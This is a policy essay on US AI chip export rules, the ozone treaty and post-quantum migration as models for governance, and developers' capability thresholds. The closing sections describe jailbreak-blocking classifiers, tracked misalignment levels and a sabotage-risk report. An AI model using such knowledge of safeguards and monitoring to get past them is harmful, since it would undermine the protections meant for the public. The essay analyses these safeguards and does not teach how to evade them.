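The Biden administration returned to worldwide tiers with the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, during its last days in office. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The new rule would have extended licensing to the whole world, with exceptions that depended on the buyer's country and security.

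The rule measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip at the time, performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,832.

Countries fell into three groups. The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan, Taiwan and ten members of the European Union, could buy chips with few restrictions. The rule kept the existing barriers against the most restricted group, which consisted of China, Russia, other countries under an American arms embargo, and Macau. The middle group contained all other countries, including India, Israel, Brazil, Poland, Singapore and Switzerland.

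Each country in the middle group had a cap of 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 H100s, for the period from 2025 to 2027. Small orders did not count towards the cap. A university or company could buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without an individual licence.

A data-centre operator could exceed the cap by obtaining an authorisation. To qualify, it had to meet American standards for cybersecurity, physical security and staff vetting, and report regularly on its chips. A company based in the United States or a partner country could apply once and then build in most of the world. It could keep no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the partner group, and no more than 7% in any one country outside the group. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. An operator from the middle group could get a separate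 authorisation for each country, each covering up to about 320,000 H100s over two years.

Such authorisations tied a larger allowance to safeguards that the operator could improve. A company in Warsaw had no control over Poland's exclusion from the partner group, but it could install better locks, vet its engineers and show an inspector where its chips were.

The rule also added a category to the export list, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of AI models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. It exempted open-weight models, as well as closed models less powerful than the best open one, since a thief would gain little by stealing a model weaker than one available for free. Under the second exemption, the lower bound for control would have risen whenever a new open model surpassed the previous best. Applying it would have required someone to decide which of two models was more powerful, which is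 much harder than reading a chip's speed from a data sheet.

### The case for the caps and the objections

Supporters of the rule mainly wanted to stop Chinese companies from evading the controls on China. A Chinese company unable to buy advanced chips directly could get them through a reseller in another country, or rent them in a data centre there. Licensing every large sale would make such purchases easier to notice, and a national cap would limit how many chips could be diverted through any one country. The administration also hoped to keep the largest training projects in the United States and partner countries, and to make foreign operators secure their chips and model weights in return for access.

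Chips were a promising product for this approach because a few companies design the best ones and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them. A data centre with 50,000 H100s needs tens of megawatts of power and is hard to hide. The Stanford study's third premise held better for these chips than it had for personal computers in the 1990s.

Many governments in the middle group disliked their classification. The European Commission objected that the rule divided the EU's single market, with ten members in the partner group and seventeen outside it. Spain was a partner and Portugal was not, so a new data centre in Porto would have counted towards a national cap while one across the border in Vigo would not. Poland and Portugal, both NATO allies, ranked below Ireland, which is not a NATO member, and this was difficult to explain to them in public.

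Nvidia, Oracle and other companies said the rule was too complex and warned that customers outside the partner group would turn to Chinese suppliers. Chinese manufacturers probably could not have replaced many American chips in 2025, because they struggled to make enough for their own market. But a country planning its data centres for the next ten years might well have hesitated to depend on a supplier whose government could lower the cap.

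In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. The Commerce Department said the rule would have held back American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

### The rule of November 2026

The replacement took eighteen months, and Morrison Foerster notes that companies were unsure in the meantime which parts of the old rule still mattered. It came into force on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule.

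The new rule formally removes most of the Diffusion Rule, including the category for model weights. By then the government had turned to controlling access to the models themselves, under an executive order of June 2026. The new rule keeps the worldwide controls on advanced chips, including certain chips made abroad with American technology. It restores the earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries and adds five countries: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary found a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sold to these five would end up elsewhere.

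Buyers with headquarters or a parent company in the United States are exempt from the licence requirement, provided that the exporter reports the sale. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without the licence that a Malaysian competitor would need. This resembles the supplier test in the EU's 5G toolbox, because the treatment depends on who owns the company as well as where the equipment goes.

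The larger change concerns remote access. In 2009 the export office said that renting out computing power over a network was not an export, and it repeated this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). This meant a Chinese company could legally rent chips abroad that it was not allowed to buy. But the January 2001 rule had already restricted remote access by barring nationals of seven countries, including Iran and North Korea, from using certain exported computers "physically or computationally".

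Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing to companies from Macau or countries under an American arms embargo. The rule covers customers that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in one of these places, wherever the data centre is. Separate sites count as one data centre if their operator networks them to share work and data as a unified whole. Data centres that already exceeded the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

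An operator could rent up to 757 H100s to Chinese customers without exceeding the limit of 12,000,000, because each H100 has a TPP of 15,832. The limit is 333 chips for Nvidia's newer B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000. It is 5,067 for the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, which has a TPP of about 2,368.

Suppose a Malaysian company wants 2,000 H100s for a data centre near Johor and plans to rent 1,000 of them to a firm from Shenzhen. Its supplier needs a licence on two grounds, the destination and the Shenzhen customer. If a Texan company owned the data centre, only the second ground would apply. If the Texan company rented just 500 chips to the firm, the supplier would need no licence. But raising the number to 1,000 a year later would be a change of use, which also needs a licence.

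The limit is low enough to prevent frontier-scale training runs. At 40% of their peak 8-bit speed, a good rate for a large training run, 757 H100s would need more than five years to perform the 10²⁶ operations that once defined a controlled model. A Chinese developer could not get around the limit by renting 757 chips from each of ten operators and linking them, because the linked sites would probably count as a single data centre.

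Running a finished model takes far less computing than training one. The quickest successful attack on the British test network Zero Energy cost about $50 of computing. A hostile group with an equally capable open-weight model could run many such attacks at once on a few dozen rented chips. The rule can delay companies from certain countries in training a powerful model, but it has almost no effect on what people do with a model they already have.

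### Which parts lasted

The hardware measure has been the most durable part of these controls. The administration that rejected the Diffusion Rule's tiers and caps kept its unit of measurement and used it to set the new limit. An exporter in California and a customs officer in Singapore can calculate the same total processing performance (TPP) from the same data sheet, without testing anything. Counting chips still provides little information about their use, and remote access makes this old weakness worse. An inspector in Johor can count every chip in the building but cannot tell who is using them from Shenzhen unless the operator keeps honest records and identifies its customers' owners.

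Country lists have been much less stable. The government abolished tier 2 in January 2001, explaining that its members "do not pose proliferation or security threats to the United States". They included Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, while Brazil was already in tier 1. All five were later in the middle group of the Diffusion Rule, and since November 2026 they have been on a short list of countries with a special risk of diversion.

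There may be good reasons for this. Singapore's place in the chip trade is very different from its place in the supercomputer market of 2001, and a fixed list would soon be wrong. Johnson mentions reports that some of the chips in deals worth $12 billion between Nvidia and the company Megaspeed may have gone to China. But a government whose country is on such a list has little reason to accept the American judgement as neutral, especially when American companies in the same country are exempt. The 2026 list is shorter than the middle group was, so it at least offends fewer governments.

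The performance limit is likely to move again, and under the Stanford test there are reasons both to raise it and to lower it. Each new generation of chips has more TPP per chip, so a fixed limit covers ever smaller data centres. In a few years it may apply to facilities that nobody would call large, and operators will ask the government to raise it, as computer makers did in the 1990s. But the computing needed for a given AI ability keeps falling, so a customer just below the limit can do more each year, which is a reason to lower it. The Commerce Department is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster advises affected companies to consider challenging both the figure and the way the rule adds up linked sites.

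## How the ozone treaty and post-quantum migration treat countries that are less ready

Under the American export tiers, countries in the lower groups received less and had to do more. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, did nearly the opposite by giving developing countries extra time and paying them to comply, and it eventually included every country. The current effort to replace encryption that a future quantum computer could break also has to reach countries with very different resources, but so far it has offered the poorer ones little beyond standards and target dates.

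The ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In the 1970s chemists worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers put in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone there. Halons, used in fire extinguishers, do even more damage per kilogram.

### How the treaty weighs chemicals

The treaty sorts the chemicals into groups and weights each one by its ozone depletion potential (ODP), which is the amount of ozone a kilogram of it destroys relative to a kilogram of CFC-11, a common refrigerant. CFC-11 therefore has an ODP of 1.0. The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* lists ODPs of 0.6 for CFC-115, 10.0 for halon-1301, and 0.055 for HCFC-22, one of the milder chemicals that replaced CFCs.

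Each government multiplies the tonnes of each chemical by that chemical's ozone-depleting potential (ODP) and adds up the results within each group. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports. Suppose a country makes 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11 (potential 1.0) and 500 tonnes of CFC-113 (0.8), imports 200 tonnes of CFC-115 (0.6), and exports 300 tonnes of CFC-11. Its production counts as 1,400 ODP tonnes (1,000 × 1.0 + 500 × 0.8), its imports as 120 (200 × 0.6) and its exports as 300 (300 × 1.0). Its consumption is therefore 1,220 ODP tonnes.

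If that was the country's level in 1986, the 25% limit for 1994 allowed it 305 ODP tonnes. It could use this allowance for 305 tonnes of CFC-11 or about 508 tonnes of CFC-115, whichever its industry needed more. Halons have a separate limit, so it could not use the allowance for them.

Officials can calculate this sum from factory and customs records alone. The ozone-depleting potentials are estimates that the parties review from time to time, and a few chemicals have a range instead of a single value, such as 0.01 to 0.04 for HCFC-121. But the damage a tonne of CFC-11 does doesn't depend on the user's skill, so the measure has no equivalent of the elicitation problem in AI testing, where results depend on how well testers draw out a model's abilities.

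### Dates that followed the substitutes

In 1987 governments agreed only to halve their CFC consumption by the late 1990s and to freeze halons, but they also agreed on a procedure for going further. At least every four years, expert panels assess the science, technology and costs, and the parties can then adjust the chemicals' ozone-depleting potentials, the limits and the dates. If the parties cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. An adjustment normally binds all parties, including those that voted against it, six months after the official notice. Adding a new chemical takes longer because it requires an amendment that each country has to accept.

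The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel judged whether substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals were ready. Many of its members worked for companies that used the chemicals, so they knew what would work in a factory. As the panel reported progress on solvents, foams and refrigerants, the parties set an end date of 2000 for CFCs in richer countries, then two years later brought it forward to 1996.

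| Chemicals | Ozone depletion potential | End date in richer countries | End date in developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halons | 3.0 to 10.0 | 1994 | 2010 |
| The five main CFCs | 0.6 to 1.0 | 1996 | 2010 |
| Methyl bromide, a pesticide | 0.6 | 2005 | 2015 |
| HCFCs, the first replacements for CFCs | 0.055 for HCFC-22 | 2020, with a small allowance for servicing until 2030 | 2030, with a small allowance until 2040 |

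The order in which the treaty phased out chemicals depended on how easily users could do without them, as well as on how destructive they were. Halons were the most destructive and were phased out first, but this was easier because owners could recycle existing stocks, and the treaty doesn't count recycling as production. Methyl bromide has the same ozone-depleting potential as CFC-115 but stayed legal for nine years longer, mainly because farmers had fewer alternatives.

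The parties can also exempt uses they agree are essential. The best-known case is asthma inhalers, which contained CFCs for years after 1996 while drug companies developed other propellants. Developing countries may still use HCFCs between 2030 and 2040, but only an average of 2.5% of their baseline a year, and only to service existing cooling and fire equipment, clean rocket engine parts, and make sprays for treating burns.

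### More time, and money to use it

*Article 5* of the ozone treaty, as published by the United Nations Environment Programme, let a developing country delay the treaty's controls if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs and halons per person a year, weighted by ozone depletion potential (ODP). For a country of 50 million people, that meant less than 15,000 ODP tonnes a year.

The ozone treaty let developing countries comply ten years later than richer ones. The delay ran from the 1990 timetable, which required richer countries to end CFCs by 2000, so developing countries had until 2010. When the richer countries moved their own deadline to 1996, the developing countries kept theirs, and the gap grew to fourteen years.

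The limit of 0.3 kilograms still applied during the delay, so no country could use the extra time to build a large CFC industry. These countries' cuts started from their average consumption in 1995 to 1997, which gave governments some reason to let consumption rise until then, though only up to the same limit.

Richer countries pay into the ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund according to the scale the United Nations uses for its own budget. The fund covers "all agreed incremental costs", such as the extra expense of converting a refrigerator factory to another coolant. By the early 2020s it had approved about $4 billion. Developing and richer countries have balanced representation on its executive committee, and if the committee can't reach consensus, a spending decision needs a majority of each group.

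Article 5 also makes a developing country's duty to comply depend partly on the support it receives. A country that has done what it can may notify the treaty's secretariat that it cannot comply because funding or technology has not arrived. The other parties must then meet to discuss the case before starting non-compliance proceedings against it. This gave donors a reason to pay, since they could hardly enforce the deadlines if they didn't.

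The ozone treaty's trade rules put pressure on countries that did not join. From 1990 members could not import CFCs or halons from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export these chemicals to non-members. The treaty extended the import ban to products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A non-member was exempt from these bans only if it showed that it was following the treaty's rules.

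This threat was credible because a few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, nearly all of them in countries that joined early. The treaty could not take effect until countries accounting for about two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption had joined. After that, any country that stayed out cut itself off from most of the market.

The treaty now has 198 parties (197 states and the European Union), which have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls. The ozone layer is projected to return to its 1980 level by 2040 across much of the world and by 2066 over Antarctica, according to the encyclopedia article *Montreal Protocol*. The effects of the fund, the trade bans and the falling price of substitutes are hard to separate, and some countries would probably have switched without the treaty.

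Cheating did occur under the ozone treaty. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, and in 2019 they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted. The scientists had detected the increase by sampling the air at distant research stations, without inspecting any factories.

### Replacing encryption before it fails

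Most secure connections on the internet rely on public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key without any earlier contact. Its security depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in any useful time. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve them, though nobody has built one yet. Post-quantum cryptography replaces the vulnerable methods with others that run on ordinary computers and should resist attacks from both ordinary and quantum computers.

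An attacker can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once a quantum computer can break the encryption. *International Inequality and Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Murphy, 2026), a policy brief for the United Nations University, explains the usual rule for judging this risk, called Mosca's inequality. Data is already in danger if the years it must stay secret plus the years needed to replace its encryption exceed the years until a quantum computer can break it. For example, if a hospital must protect its records for 30 years, needs 5 years to change its systems, and expects such a computer in 2040, 14 years away, the total of 35 years exceeds 14. A thief who copies the encrypted records now will probably be able to read them while they still need to be secret.

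There are only estimates of when a quantum computer will be able to break today's public-key encryption. The NIS Cooperation Group's *A Coordinated Implementation Roadmap for the Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2025) relies on a German government study, according to which such a machine will likely exist by 2040 at the latest, and possibly within about ten years if recent advances hold up. The roadmap also cites a survey in which experts put the chance within the next decade at 19% to 34%.

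The group, which also wrote the EU's 5G toolbox, sorts uses of encryption into high, medium and low risk. The risk level depends on how weak the current method is against a quantum computer, how much harm a break would cause, and how long it would take to replace the method. A use is high-risk if the information must stay secret for at least ten years and a leak after that would still do significant damage. It is also high-risk if replacement would take more than eight years and an attack would do great harm, as with the signatures that prove a software update is genuine.

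Governments should have a first national plan for post-quantum migration by the end of 2026, migrate high-risk uses by the end of 2030, and migrate medium-risk uses and as many low-risk ones as feasible by the end of 2035. A hospital would have to protect patient records by 2030 but could probably leave canteen orders until 2035. *Roadmap for the Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Da Pieve, 2026), a presentation by a European Commission official, applies the 2030 date to critical infrastructure such as water, energy, health care, finance and transport.

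These dates are recommendations and are the same for Malta and Germany. In September 2026, less than four months before the first deadline, the European Commission's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* page linked to national documents from only France and the Netherlands. Other governments may have had plans that the page did not list. A month later, *Germany PQC Guideline* (Ivezic, 2026) described a German document with targets for 2026, 2030 and 2035.

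Ivezic (2026), in *PQC Migration Timeline Now Tracks 162 Milestones*, counted 162 post-quantum migration milestones across 24 jurisdictions and noted that regulators keep choosing earlier dates. Britain's cybersecurity centre reaffirmed its timetable on 2 December 2026, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI speeds up Europe’s post-quantum encryption race* (2026). The centre wants organisations to find their vulnerable systems by 2028, replace the most important by the start of 2031, and finish in 2035.

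### Waiting for suppliers

An organisation can accept all these dates and still miss them, because it relies on suppliers for most of its encryption. Under the roadmap, every organisation should start talking to its suppliers. *The Missing Pillar in Quantum-Safe 6G* (Aijaz, 2026) points out that telecom equipment often has cryptographic functions built into chips that were designed years earlier. An operator may therefore break a rule because of its supplier's schedule rather than its own neglect. Aijaz works for Toshiba, but an independent buyer would face the same problem.

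MoveTheNeedle.news gives the example of an energy company that wants to protect software updates for substation equipment. The new digital signatures are much larger, and some older devices may not have room for them. Others have the old method of checking signatures built into their hardware. The company may have to ask a component maker several steps down the supply chain whether a device can be updated remotely or someone has to go and replace it.

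The new cryptographic methods may not last either, a risk that people buying refrigerators with new coolants in 1996 did not face. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that one of its models had helped find a weakness in HAWK, an experimental signature method that was a candidate for an American standard. HAWK's designers withdrew it. To guard against such weaknesses, the European roadmap recommends combining an old method with a new one where possible, so that an attacker has to break both. It also recommends products whose owners can change the cryptography without replacing the device.

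### Who is ready, and who depends on others

*A Global Readiness and Sovereignty Capability Model for Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration* (Bouke, 2026) gives each of 57 countries 16 scores based on public evidence. Five measure readiness: whether the country has a strategy, has listed its vulnerable systems, has adopted standards, has started using post-quantum cryptography, and has trained enough people. The other eleven cover its general skill in cryptography, its control over post-quantum technology, and its dependence on foreign suppliers. Each of the 912 scores runs from 0 to 4 and has a written justification.

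Separately from readiness, Bouke asked which countries can make post-quantum technology themselves. A country counts as a "maker" if it scores at least 3 for designing, building or officially testing the new methods and a lasting institution supports the work. Senegal scored 3 for design because a university group had submitted its own method to an international competition, but this single academic result was not enough for it to count as a maker.

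Twenty countries were makers. Eleven had considerable general skill but depended on others for post-quantum technology, and 25 were weak in both skill and readiness. Singapore was the only country in its class. It scored 2.6 for readiness, the same as South Korea, but the maximum of 4 for dependence on foreign suppliers. A rich country can therefore become ready by buying foreign technology, but if the new methods fail, it will have to wait for others to fix them.

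The 18 African countries averaged 0.6 for readiness and 3.9 for dependence, compared with 2.2 and 1.9 for the 11 European ones. None of the African countries was a maker. Kenya, for instance, runs a national digital certificate system on a foreign company's platform and hardware.

These figures are less precise than they look. A second person rescored 220 items across 20 countries and chose exactly the same score for 53% of them. The two scorers agreed on whether a country was a maker in 14 of the 20. The second person did not rescore readiness, but the readiness scores roughly match independent rankings of national cybersecurity. Bouke searched mainly in English and gave the lower score wherever evidence was missing, so a country whose plan is unpublished, or published only in Portuguese, may look worse than it is. The sample excludes countries with almost no public evidence, such as Mauritania.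 The large gap between Europe and Africa is probably real, but the order of countries with similar scores may be unreliable.

The American government estimated in 2024 that its federal agencies would spend about $7.1 billion on post-quantum migration by 2035, and Murphy expects the worldwide total to reach tens or hundreds of billions. A country that cannot afford its share must accept that attackers will read its data, disconnect important systems from the internet, or take the money from other public services.

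Murphy proposes international funding for risk audits first, then for training, and then for replacing vulnerable encryption. The audits have to come first because a government can't estimate the cost of replacement until it knows where it uses that encryption. Murphy gives no estimate for any poorer country, presumably for the same reason. An earlier proposal would have given much of this work to USAID, the American aid agency, which the US government has since closed. A fund with many contributors would at least depend less on one country's politics.

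### Why one group got a fund and the other got a timetable

The ozone treaty tied funding and trade access to its deadlines. Post-quantum migration has nothing comparable at the global level, although European product law may help a little. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require security features in digital products sold in the EU, and manufacturers may well sell the same products in places like Nairobi.

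Much of the difference comes from who suffers when a country does nothing. CFCs from India would have thinned the ozone layer over Canada too, so Canadian money spent in India protected Canadians. If Kenya keeps its old encryption, most of the exposed secrets will be Kenyan. Its banks and foreign partners would also suffer, but donors have less reason to pay for Kenya's migration.

Frontier AI is closer to CFCs in this respect, since a weakly controlled model in one country can harm people in all the others. But a state that keeps a powerful hacking model may gain a military advantage over its rivals, which no government gained from CFC spray cans, so governments may not all want to avoid the shared harm.

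Having few producers also helps, because members of an AI agreement could refuse to supply the best models and chips to countries outside it, as members of the ozone treaty did with CFCs. This leverage would not last as long, because a CFC factory in a non-member country needed equipment and raw materials, while a copied or open-weight model can cross a border without passing through customs. The threat would also be weak unless both the United States and China joined and stayed.

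The measure is much weaker for AI. A government can calculate its CFC consumption from invoices, and other countries can check the total by sampling the air. A model's score depends partly on the tester, and other countries have no equivalent of air sampling to detect a secret model. Reviews would also have to be more frequent. At AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of cyber task that models can handle would grow more than a thousandfold in the four years the ozone treaty allows between assessments.

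Having substitutes available is the hardest condition to meet for AI. People who bought refrigerators wanted cold food and didn't care which gas was in the pipes, but a company that buys an AI model to find weak points in its own network wants the same ability that an attacker wants. Two partial substitutes, models with strong safeguards and access only for approved users, could replace unrestricted access for many purposes. The ozone treaty's exemption for essential uses might also carry over to AI, for example to let hospitals and power companies use a restricted model for defence.

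A long delay for weaker states would be more dangerous with AI than it was with CFCs. The harm from CFCs grew with the amount released, and the per-person limit kept the late starters' share small. If an AI agreement gave a country ten years before it had to check who was renting its data centres, a criminal group turned away by every other country could run a hacking model there and attack hospitals on five continents. The damage would not depend on the country's size or how much AI its own citizens used, and the delay would attract such groups.

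This objection is strong against delaying every duty, but weaker against delaying only some. A country without a frontier developer or large data centres does little harm by taking ten years to set up its own testing institute, as long as it can use another country's results in the meantime. But protecting model weights and checking the customers of large data centres would need the same deadline everywhere. The European encryption roadmap already works somewhat like this, because its deadlines depend on what a failure would expose, not on which government is responsible. The ozone treaty's protection for countries whose funding has not arrived would be too risky for duties that cannot wait, so donors would have to pay well before the deadline.

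## How AI developers turn test results into risk tiers

AI developers sort their models by test results because they have nothing like the customs records that the ozone treaty relies on. Each leading company has written its own rules for interpreting those results. In most of these rules, the company promises that if a model has a certain dangerous ability, it will put certain protections in place before releasing the model, and sometimes before developing it further.

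*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped devise the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 with the American non-profit METR, says one of the original aims was to give companies a strong reason to build better protections quickly. A company has such a reason once it has said publicly that training a model without those protections is unsafe, though the reason is weaker if the company can easily change its promise.

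### Four frameworks

Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI published a Chinese framework that other developers could adopt.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. It has four capability thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that people rely on so heavily that the systems could carry out damaging sabotage, and one concerns AI that automates research or speeds it up dramatically.

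None of the four covers cyberattacks, so the same hacking ability can put a model in OpenAI's highest tier without crossing any threshold at Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds the omission odd, though he understands the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model rated "High" could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and one rated "Critical" could create new ones. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing a High model and while developing a Critical one. In May 2026, OpenAI wrote that the framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

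Google calls its thresholds critical capability levels. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company added lower "tracked" levels for weapons and for misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. The Chinese framework also has two lines. A model past a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. A model past a red line must stay out of use, or its developer must suspend work on it.

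| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version described | July 2026 | April 2025 | September 2026 | July 2025 |
| Levels | Separate thresholds without a common scale | High and Critical | Critical levels, some with a tracked level below | Yellow and red lines |
| Biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
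| Manipulation of people | No | Removed in 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All of the American frameworks have changed substantially. Anthropic first sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), a scale modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories. Since October 2024, an ASL has meant a set of safeguards, so one model can need strong protection against misuse in biology and ordinary protection elsewhere. In February 2026, the company stopped listing the exact controls that future models would need because it had found such lists too rigid.

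OpenAI began with four levels and four categories, including persuasion, which it removed in April 2025. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said it would address the problem through its rules for users instead. In 2026, the company published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets legal requirements. That document includes a section on harmful manipulation, probably because the EU's code of practice for AI developers names this risk.

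### From a threat to a safeguard

Biological weapons are a good example because all four frameworks cover them. The process begins with a threat scenario in which someone with a science degree but little laboratory experience wants to grow and release a known pathogen. Textbooks contain much of the theory, but a beginner makes mistakes that an experienced scientist would notice and that a model might also detect.

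The developer then has to define how much help is too much. Anthropic sets its lower threshold at models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use such weapons. Its higher threshold concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a team with millions of dollars could use the model in place of a specialist whose skills perhaps a few hundred people in the world have.

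OpenAI's High level is close to Anthropic's lower threshold. It applies to a model that gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", meaning help they could not have got from the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's higher threshold also uses a fixed baseline, the best AI models of 2023. Without a fixed baseline, a developer could compare each model with the previous one, find a small difference every time, and never conclude that a model had reached the threshold.

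Developers can't let beginners build a real weapon as a test, so they test parts of the task. For example, they ask the model questions about laboratory problems, or compare how people perform with and without the model. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a technical report on the model, describes one such comparison. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25%, and those who also had the model averaged 63%.

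That makes the plan about two and a half times as good, but writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out. The result didn't show that the model could take a novice all the way to a weapon, but it became hard to argue that the model couldn't. Anthropic said it "could no longer confidently rule out" such help, and in May 2025 it released the model with its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution.

These safeguards work in layers. Smaller AI models called classifiers read the conversation as it happens and block dangerous questions or answers. Anthropic also runs more powerful classifiers afterwards to find jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past safeguards. Some vetted users, such as researchers with a legitimate need, can get answers without the filter. The company pays outsiders who report new jailbreaks, then tries to retrain the classifiers to block those jailbreaks.

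### Ruling a capability in and ruling it out

A tester can show that a model has reached a capability threshold by getting it to do the dangerous task under fair conditions. AISI did this when GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy, AISI's simulated company network. A single success is informative even if the tester was clumsy, but a single failure doesn't show that the model is below the threshold, because someone with more money or better tools might have succeeded.

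To show that a model has not crossed a threshold, a developer therefore needs an argument about what other people could do with it. The easiest argument is that the model fails tasks well below the threshold. If it cannot answer basic questions about growing a virus, it almost certainly can't guide a beginner through the whole process. If the model passes the easy tasks, the developer can no longer make this argument, but still hasn't shown that the model is dangerous. This uncertainty is harder to resolve for biological weapons than for hacking. A tester can build a network and let the model attack it, but the tests that could settle the question for biological weapons are slow, expensive or unethical.

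How a company treats a model in the gap depends on where the burden of proof lies. If the company only has to act when there is proof that a model has crossed the line, most uncertain models will count as safe. gentic.news makes this criticism and suggests intermediate warning levels, which Google's tracked levels and the Chinese yellow lines roughly provide. When Shanghai AI Laboratory tested a range of models in 2025, it found none past a red line but could not rule out that most had passed the yellow line for biology and chemistry.

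Anthropic's October 2024 rules required the company to make a positive case that a model was far enough from the threshold, or else apply the stronger safeguards. Making that case became harder with each model. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, but admitted that the decision was more subjective than it would have liked. It published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model instead of relying on that decision alone.

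Developers have good reasons to add safeguards before the evidence of danger is complete. An unnecessary filter inconveniences some biology students but can be switched off, whereas a developer cannot take back stolen weights or answers that a model has already given. Good safeguards also take months to build, so a company that waits for proof that its model is dangerous will not have them ready in time. This may be why Anthropic added protections for both of its biological thresholds to a 2026 model, Claude Mythos 5, though it judged that the model met only the lower one.

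Safeguards can also do harm, such as when a filter blocks a vaccine researcher. Acting early makes most sense when a safeguard does little harm and can be reversed, and less sense when it would keep a useful model from everybody.

### Acting on a forecast

In November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met a threshold for AI research done by AI, because of models it did not yet have. One way to meet this threshold is for AI capabilities to progress twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, with automation plausibly causing much of the difference.

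Anthropic gives an example of what "twice as fast" means. If developers use 3 times as much computing in a normal year and their methods become 3 times as efficient, the effective scale of training grows 9-fold. Two such years would give 81-fold growth (9 × 9), so progress is twice as fast if 81-fold growth takes one year.

In August, Anthropic put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR reviewed the unpublished figures and calculated a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) writes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

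The gap between 1.97 and 2 is surely much smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. The answer here depended on judgement, even though a line this sharp looks objective. The definition has also changed. Anthropic added a research threshold in 2024, split it in 2025, and revised it several times in 2026, remarking that it had "proven difficult to operationalize".

On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. As Zinner explains, both statements can be true, and using forecasts makes sense because by the time faster progress shows up in test scores, the research behind it has already happened. But forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than tests. Anthropic did not say which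 future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected, and it removed some of its forecasts from what METR could publish.

### What a safety case adds

Developers can use a threshold to decide when to worry, but not to judge whether their protections are good enough. For that, they increasingly write a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough in a particular use. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and oil platforms.

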